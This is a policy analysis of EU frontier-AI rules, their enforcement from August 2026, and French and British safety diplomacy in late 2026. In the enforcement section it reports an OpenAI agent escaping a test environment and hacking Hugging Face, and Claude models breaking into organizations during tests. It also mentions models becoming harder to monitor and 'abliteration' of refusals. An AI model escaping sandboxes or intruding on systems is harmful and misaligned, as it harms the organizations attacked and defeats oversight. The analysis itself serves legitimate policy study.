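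### Would the EU have delayed the rules anyway?

The EU would very probably have delayed its high-risk AI rules even if Kamala Harris had won the US election. In November 2025, less than nine months before the first duties were due to start, the EU had no finished standards, and some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Large European companies wanted a two-year pause, and France and Germany supported simplification. The Commission would have faced the same problems and complaints under a President Harris. It would also have had the same simplification program, which EU leaders had asked for before Americans voted.

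The choice of which rules to delay is further evidence for domestic causes. During the months of American threats, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case and, shortly before Lutnick's visit, opened investigations into Amazon and Microsoft under the Digital Markets Act. It kept enforcing the laws that Washington attacked by name while delaying rules that European companies had complained about. If the Commission had mainly wanted to appease Trump, it would more likely have done the reverse.

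A reasonable objection is that the Commission may have offered changes to the AI Act so that it could keep the platform laws. The delay would have been an easy concession because many Europeans wanted it anyway, and De La Feld remarks that the November package was already friendly to US multinationals. The objection also fits the official's comment about engaging with Washington. But when Lutnick and Greer arrived five days later, they did not treat the proposal as a concession that earned lower tariffs. And if the delay was easy to concede because Europeans already wanted it, domestic demand was still the main reason for it.

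American pressure could more plausibly have affected the length of the delay. The draft that leaked in early November contained a one-year grace period for high-risk systems, while the final proposal two weeks later allowed a delay of up to 16 months for the listed uses. The planned delay may have grown in those two weeks, but European companies had asked for 24 months, so American pressure isn't needed to explain the increase. Parliament and the member states introduced the fixed dates later.

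Parliament's large majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Duties were about to start and companies had no standards to follow, so a vote against the law would have caused them immediate confusion. Some members may also have voted for it mainly because they wanted the new bans. Still, legislators with doubts about the Commission's plan could change it. They restored the staff training duty in a weaker form and rejected the flexible start date, but neither Parliament nor the Council tried to keep the original date of August 2026.

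The delay is closely linked to the withdrawal of the liability directive. Virkkunen promoted both, both belong to the Commission's competitiveness agenda, and France supported less regulation each time. Together they strengthen the domestic explanation somewhat, but less than two independent cases would.

### Rules about uses

The delay was a retreat, since the EU postponed safety duties it had already enacted. But it is only weak evidence of a retreat on frontier AI, because the postponed duties depend on how AI is used. A model that could help someone attack a power grid falls under them only if someone puts it to one of the listed uses or builds it into a regulated product.

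The delay affects some products built on frontier models. For example, a company that uses a frontier model to rank job applicants now has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, and more companies build such products each year. The postponed duties would have made the company check its hiring tool for bias, errors and poor human oversight, but they would not have required the model's developer to find out whether the model could help design a biological weapon.

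The duties on developers of general-purpose models come from a different part of the Act, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendment did not suspend or defer them. These duties fall mostly on American companies, so US pressure should have been most visible there if Washington was steering European AI policy.

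## The EU's rules for the most powerful models

In late April 2025 the US government wrote to the European Commission to object to draft guidance for developers of the most powerful AI models. It usually complained about digital taxes and platform laws, so the letter is rare evidence of direct American pressure on frontier AI rules. The Commission published the guidance in July anyway. The Digital Omnibus later left the underlying duties in place, and the Commission has been enforcing them since August 2026.

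### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. According to the consolidated law in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

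Article 55 of the Act gives these companies four duties:

- They have to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests.
- They have to assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from the model's development, release or use.
- They have to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
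- They have to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The duties started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Biden's order had required developers only to report what they found, so on paper the EU has gone well beyond anything the US federal government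 has adopted.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a developer must report an incident. Until European standards exist, the Act leaves these details to a code of practice. A developer can show that it complies with the law by following the Code, or else it has to convince the Commission by other means.

The Commission had 13 outside experts draft the Code, starting in September 2024, two months before the US vote. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Around 1,000 interested parties, including governments, AI companies, copyright holders and digital rights groups, commented on three drafts (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*). Campaigners complained that large technology companies had structural advantages in the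 process. The lobby group CCIA replied that model developers made up only 5 percent of the participants, though the Code was mainly about them.

The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission missed that date. CCIA blamed months of debate over proposals that it said went beyond the Act. Haeck also mentions heavy lobbying by the US government.

### What the companies and Washington wanted

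The companies objected first. In February 2025 a Google executive said the draft went too far on copyright and third-party testing. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli also quote Kaplan in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* as saying that the United States now had an administration "prepared to help" defend its technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood their experience.

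Kaplan's remark is the kind of evidence needed to show that the election emboldened American companies, because Meta was openly treating the new administration as an ally against a rule on frontier AI. However, an AI Office official said in May that US companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the Code since Trump took office (Kroet 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official had an obvious reason to play down a conflict, but Meta also had more to gain from a friendly administration than companies that intended to sign the Code.

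The US Mission to the EU then sent its letter about the third draft to the Commission and several European governments. The mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and that the Code had to do more to enable innovation, which was by then the Commission's own stated aim. A person familiar with the letter told Volpicelli and colleagues that it also criticized the AI Act as a whole, called the Code excessively burdensome and offered help from American technical experts. Haeck found that many of its points repeated what US companies and lobbyists had been saying for months.

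Accounts of the central demand differ. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes a demand to withdraw the Code. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, report a milder one, that the EU not adopt the Code in its current form. The Commission could partly meet the milder demand by redrafting, so its decision to publish a Code doesn't by itself prove that it resisted.

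The letter only partly meets Simmons and colleagues' tests for coercion. It shows who applied the pressure and what they wanted, but not how they would enforce the demand, since none of these reports mentions a penalty. European officials already knew about Trump's tariff threats, so they may not have needed a reminder.

### What the July text kept and dropped

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

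The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, and the final chapter has 10, mostly because the drafters merged some. A signatory still has to write a safety framework, define in advance which risks it would accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act has no such deadlines for these models, so the final text still contains the kind of detail the US mission had objected to.

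The drafters also kept the outside testing that Google had opposed. They moved it from a separate commitment to an appendix, which excuses a company if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Outside testing is still the default, though a company could abuse these exceptions, especially the second, because few organizations can test a frontier model.

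The clearest cut came in March 2025, when the third draft removed "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that every signatory must manage. Benifei and other members of the European Parliament opposed the change. The American letter did not cause it, because the letter came about six weeks later, but Trump had already been in office for seven weeks and US companies had been lobbying throughout. Britain's AISI had also stopped working on bias the month before. Both changes suited an administration that had just demanded AI free of "ideological bias", and of all the cuts to the Code, this one is the most likely to reflect American influence.

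The drafters could also have had a legal reason for the cut. The Act's definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models. Large-scale discrimination may not qualify, because a simple hiring program can cause it too. Whatever the motive, the drafters kept biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control on the mandatory list, so the cut was not a retreat on the severe risks that frontier AI policy is about.

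### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and Kaplan repeated the complaint that the Code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk had been one of Trump's largest donors, yet his company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which deals with frontier risk. It signed no other chapter and objected to the rules on copyright.

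Article 55 still applied to Meta after it refused to sign the Code. The Commission had promised signatories more trust and less paperwork, so a company that did not sign could expect closer questioning about how it complied.

The American signatures also make it seem less likely that the US government's letter reflected a united industry demand. Google signed the Code five months after criticizing it. Several of these companies had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and much of the safety chapter therefore committed them to doing more carefully what they said they were already doing.

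### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Legislators had already reopened the AI Act for the Digital Omnibus and could easily have weakened these rules, but they left Article 55 unchanged. Its four duties in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 are word for word those adopted in 2024, and the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

They also gave the AI Office its larger enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office's sole authority has exceptions for AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border management, the courts and some financial institutions. National authorities still oversee many sensitive uses of AI, but oversight of the companies that build the models has become more centralized.

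### Why the EU spared its frontier rules

The EU kept the duties that fall mainly on American companies and delayed the ones that affect thousands of European businesses, which is roughly the opposite of what the US-pressure account predicts.

A defender of that account could reply that Washington never pushed very hard on frontier AI. The mission's letter contained no known threat, whereas US officials later tied tariff relief to changes in the EU's platform laws. That is a reasonable point, so the case shows only that the Commission could withstand a fairly mild request. We don't know what it would have done if Trump had threatened tariffs over Article 55. But if Washington barely tried, American pressure explains little about frontier policy in Brussels.

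No known document shows that the EU gave up the high-risk dates to protect the frontier rules, though the defender could also suggest that it did.

The shared-pressure account fits the pattern much better, because the high-risk duties were the ones most European firms cared about. Even Mistral, which had fought binding rules for models in 2023, signed the Code.

The EU's official reasons for delaying the high-risk rules, late standards and unprepared national authorities, did not apply to frontier models. Frontier developers had a finished Code to follow, and the Commission enforced their duties itself.

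Competition with the United States could have influenced the EU even without threats. In mid-2025 the Washington think tank CEPA asked whether Europe's talk of a pause was a "Washington effect", with leaders afraid of being left behind as Trump removed American rules. That fear may have contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. But Trump had removed rules for frontier developers, so if the EU had been matching American policy, it would have loosened its own rules for those developers.

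The Commission did depend on its suppliers, but that doesn't explain the outcome either. In spring 2026 it was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with dangerous cyberattack abilities. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes OpenAI's offer of its own new model as an attempt to present itself as an alternative. The Commission then relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, much as Britain's AISI did.

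Virkkunen reached a different conclusion from British ministers, telling a member of the European Parliament that from August 2026 companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models (Agence Europe). Less than a month after Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary access before British MPs, the EU had a legal power to demand access for evaluation, although it isn't clear how far that power applies before a model goes on sale. The EU's larger market probably made the Commission more confident that companies would not leave.

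### Enforcement since August 2026

The strongest objection to this argument is that the EU kept its frontier rules but appeased Washington by not enforcing them. The Commission did have reason to enforce them lightly. When enforcement began, Fortune (2026) observed that large EU antitrust fines had already angered Trump and that Europe relied heavily on American software.

The year without enforcement powers is poor evidence for this reply, because legislators wrote that delay into the Act before the US election. During that year the AI Office held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that these talks will continue as the first tool of choice and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". A company could have taken that to mean it had little to fear.

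The AI Office was also small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A staff shortage would limit enforcement under any US president.

Two incidents tested the new rules almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before the news became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). So companies were already reporting some incidents before the Commission could punish them for not doing so.

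The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

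In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The outside testing that Google had tried to remove from the Code was therefore one of the first things the AI Office asked about. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

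In November, the Commission sent both companies more questions, including about the number of incidents, changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these questions and an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the EU to use its full powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

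On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

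This suggests the Commission had not given up on enforcement, and four months is too short a time to expect fines. But the hacking incidents would have embarrassed any regulator into acting, so the record doesn't show how strict the Commission would have been without them. In November Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, and the Financial Times, as summarized by Uuk, reported that Brussels hoped a weaker president would make a global agreement on AI easier. The Commission had sent its first requests ten weeks before that election, though it may have felt freer to consider formal investigations afterwards.

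The investigations may fail because of the law's wording rather than American pressure. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The Commission's best counterargument is that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exclusion would also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. European legislators created this uncertainty before the US election, so dropping the investigations because of it would not show that Washington had influenced the Commission. It would be much more suspicious if the Commission dropped them during tariff talks without giving a legal explanation.

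## French and British safety diplomacy in late 2026

In November 2026, while the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, France and Britain returned to frontier AI safety through diplomacy. Emmanuel Macron persuaded a small group of governments and companies to sign a declaration on the risks of the most powerful models, and Andy Burnham proposed a worldwide agreement to keep AI under human control. Donald Trump was in office both then and in early 2025, when Britain let its frontier AI bill slip, so something else must have changed.

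### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that around 50 people had joined the discussions at the Élysée Palace or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Macron wrote afterwards that AI "poses real risks to our collective security", in a post quoted in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

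The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, none of which were mentioned in the declaration from Macron's February 2025 summit. It commits governments, researchers and developers to building a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository.

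Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to install mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". This is probably the most useful promise in the text, because the EU's AI Act may not cover models at those stages.

The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. They also recognized that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage from AI, including damage that crosses borders. It is a little surprising that France signed this passage, because it had led the opposition to the EU's AI Liability Directive, but the passage does not commit anyone to pass a law.

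On open models, the signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open release, and did not say what a developer should do when the two conflict. Mistral and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, could sign this without changing anything.

### Does the Paris Call lack force?

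The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The wording supports the complaint. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and this support should be consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets AISI test its models for a few days could therefore say it complies. On incident reports, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

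The declaration contains one strict-sounding promise, to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. How much this requires depends on the country. Developers already have legal duties of this kind in the EU, but Britain has none for frontier models, so a company could keep the promise there without doing anything new.

CeSIA's criticism is therefore fair if the Paris Call is judged as regulation, but the Call is much more specific than the February 2025 summit declaration and somewhat more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

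### Who signed and who stayed out

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also supported the declaration, including Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero.

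The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but Google had signed it, so Google's absence is harder to predict from its record. China had signed the weaker 2025 text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, which suggests that the US government was willing to be associated with the event even though it did not endorse the result.

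It is less clear whether Britain signed. Burnham joined Macron's call. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he offered AISI's expertise and said AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. It does not mention a signature, and Britain was not on the Canadian list. But that list was "being updated", and the Dutch government's version, published the next morning, includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

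The Dutch government's list deserves some weight because the government was a signatory and had an official text to publish. But it leaves out Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes, so at least one of the two lists was wrong or out of date. Stanciuc, writing on the evening of 10 November, still counted six countries. Britain probably joined late, but no known British statement confirms this.

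Britain, like the United States, did not sign the February 2025 declaration. If Britain signed in 2026 without the United States, that would show it was willing to act differently from the United States on a safety text, at least one that required very little of it.

Britain had been more reluctant to accept stricter wording. On 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory steps before a model's release. The government was more comfortable with cooperation that did not change the law. On 12 November, three days after the Paris Call, Kanishka Narayan signed an agreement with Norway under which AISI and its Norwegian counterpart will share methods for testing advanced models. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement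 of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham presented a larger plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He wanted countries to agree urgently on four "guardrails", as the Prime Minister's Office calls them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
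- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain would try to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. AISI was to publish proposals for technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

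The second and third guardrails resemble the Paris Call and duties that EU law already imposes. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. AISI had told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (summarized in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). None of the four guardrails would let a government stop a release. Less than two weeks earlier, a Commons committee had found that the lack of this power was one of ten gaps in British law.

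### The reasons Burnham gave

Burnham said frontier models were improving much faster than anyone had expected. He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" because people might be unable to understand or control the result.

His main source was a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the same day. The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) relates some of the evidence in it:

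| Source | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work by AI agents that each researcher directs per working day | Half an eight-hour day | Nearly six eight-hour days |
| Anthropic: share of research and development led by AI, with people supervising | Under 1 percent | 26 percent |

The testing organization METR estimated that this had made models improve about twice as fast as before. OpenAI had also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first model in the "High" category for self-improvement. Ministers could not have known any of this when they let the frontier bill slip in early 2025, because most of the change happened within 2026.

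Burnham also cited the previous week's cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The investigation was ongoing, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's defenses and promised to consider whether the government's cybersecurity bill should cover public services.

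Burnham had told Macron on 9 November, before the attack, that AI would top the G20 agenda. The attack made the danger easier to explain, but the plan more likely came from the earlier incidents involving American models, the evidence of faster progress and months of pressure from MPs. Over the weekend before the hearing, Burnham had telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to ask what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. Part of his information therefore came from companies he might one day have to regulate, although AISI could check some of it.

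### France's second Paris call

On 2 December, 23 days after the safety declaration, Macron's office published another appeal, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (Élysée, 2026), on the occasion of a summit for European technology companies. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, co-hosted the summit, according to Euronews' *Macron and Jetten to co-host tech creators summit in Paris* (2026). The Netherlands had signed the safety declaration too.

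Macron called for more public and private investment in AI so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies against replacing junior staff with language models (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)). On the day of the Paris Tech Creators summit, the Élysée also announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe controls. Eight European companies joined forces at the summit to "win the AI race" (Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026)).

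European industry had asked for something like this. In *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had warned that Europe was losing competitiveness "each and every day" in a crisis largely of its own making. Mistral therefore supported both a stronger European industry and the safety declaration, which it signed.

In December 2026, the French government asked frontier developers for testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports, while still pursuing competitiveness. The pressure to compete was at least as strong then as in 2023, when France opposed binding rules for foundation models. France's return to safety is therefore hard to explain with the simplest form of the shared-pressure account.

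One explanation is that these requests place almost no burden on French companies. The promises are voluntary and matter most for the American companies with the most powerful models. Dependence on those companies can also explain both policies, because a government that relies on foreign models wants to know whether they are safe and wants an alternative in case it loses access. In a joint paper from September (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the French and Dutch governments said they wanted to "double down" on European action on both the development of frontier models and access to them.

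The Paris Call makes a similar connection. Its signatories say they want to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and that companies need a predictable legal framework. Macron had argued at the 2025 summit that people would reject AI if they did not trust it, so this part of his position had changed less than the list of risks.

### The same American president

The Paris Call and Burnham's plan both came while Trump was in the White House, so his presence there was not enough to keep allied governments quiet about frontier risks. France is the clearer test because it kept the same president, while Britain changed prime ministers. Macron hosted a summit in February 2025 that barely dealt with severe risks, but in November 2026 he asked governments and companies to act on them.

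By November 2026, models from leading companies had broken into real organizations during tests, and AI was doing a substantial share of AI research. These developments gave Britain and France a reason to return to frontier AI safety that was unrelated to who governed the United States.

The return to safety counts against a strong version of the US election explanation, in which Washington's attitude determines its allies' attitudes. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which Washington's attitude is one influence among several. Trump's victory may still have discouraged Britain from regulating in 2025, as the Guardian's source said, and the events of 2026 may then have been alarming enough to outweigh that influence.

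A return to safety policy should meet the same standard as a retreat from it. By that standard, much of the Paris Call and all of Burnham's guardrails are so far only a change of tone. The British government has not restored the testing duty it dropped.

### Trump's change of tone

Trump's statements about AI risk and regulation varied over the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, which he named the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters, according to Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of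 robust regulation".

A defender of the US election explanation could therefore say that France and Britain were still following Washington and became bolder only after Trump softened. The order of events weakly supports this.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | European Commission | Sends developers its first formal questions under its new powers |
| 14 September | Trump | Calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
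| By 22 September | Finland and others | Call for AI to remain under human control |
| 4 October | Trump | Announces an AI task force |
| Early November | Trump | Says he does not mind guardrails |
| 9 November | France and others | Sign the Paris Call |
| 19 November | Trump | Opposes "robust regulation" |
| 30 November | Burnham | Proposes four guardrails and the Manchester Compact |

The Commission began questioning developers before Trump's tone changed, and Finland's declaration appeared around the time he was still dismissing the risk. Macron and Burnham acted after he softened his tone, which may have made their plans look less provocative. But Burnham also acted 11 days after Trump restated his opposition to strict rules.

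The US midterm elections complicate this further. Macron held his meeting within days of Trump's party losing Congress. He had presumably started planning it before the vote, but the result may have made it easier for other governments to sign.

It is also quite possible that the same events moved Trump and the Europeans separately. The models that broke into other organizations belonged to American companies, and the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from American laboratories. In that case, the similar timing is an example of Galton's problem. Several governments were reacting to one cause, so we cannot infer from the timing who influenced whom.

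### Avoiding a law on American companies

As planned, neither the Paris Call nor the Manchester Compact would impose any duty on American companies under French or British law. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for a law. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds ruled out a domestic law on frontier AI. We would expect this from supplier dependence, because a government is more likely to lose access to the models if it imposes a binding duty than if it seeks voluntary promises or holds international talks.

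A reasonable argument for going through the G20 is that a common standard would leave companies with no better country to move to. The G20 also includes the United States and China, which both stayed out of the Paris Call, so an agreement there could accomplish far more.

The G20 works by consensus, and Trump will still be president in November 2027. If Britain waits for a text that his administration accepts, it in effect lets Washington veto the timing of British law, even if no American threatens anything. The United States does sign international texts on AI when they suit it. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that, a week after the Paris Call, officials from ten countries, including the United States and Britain, signed a declaration on preventing the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. That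 agreement protects American companies' technology, whereas under the Manchester Compact those companies would be asked to let outsiders check their work.

Burnham conceded to the Liaison Committee that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit, because the technology was moving so fast. The cybersecurity bill gives him one way to do so, but he acknowledged that it would not be enough.
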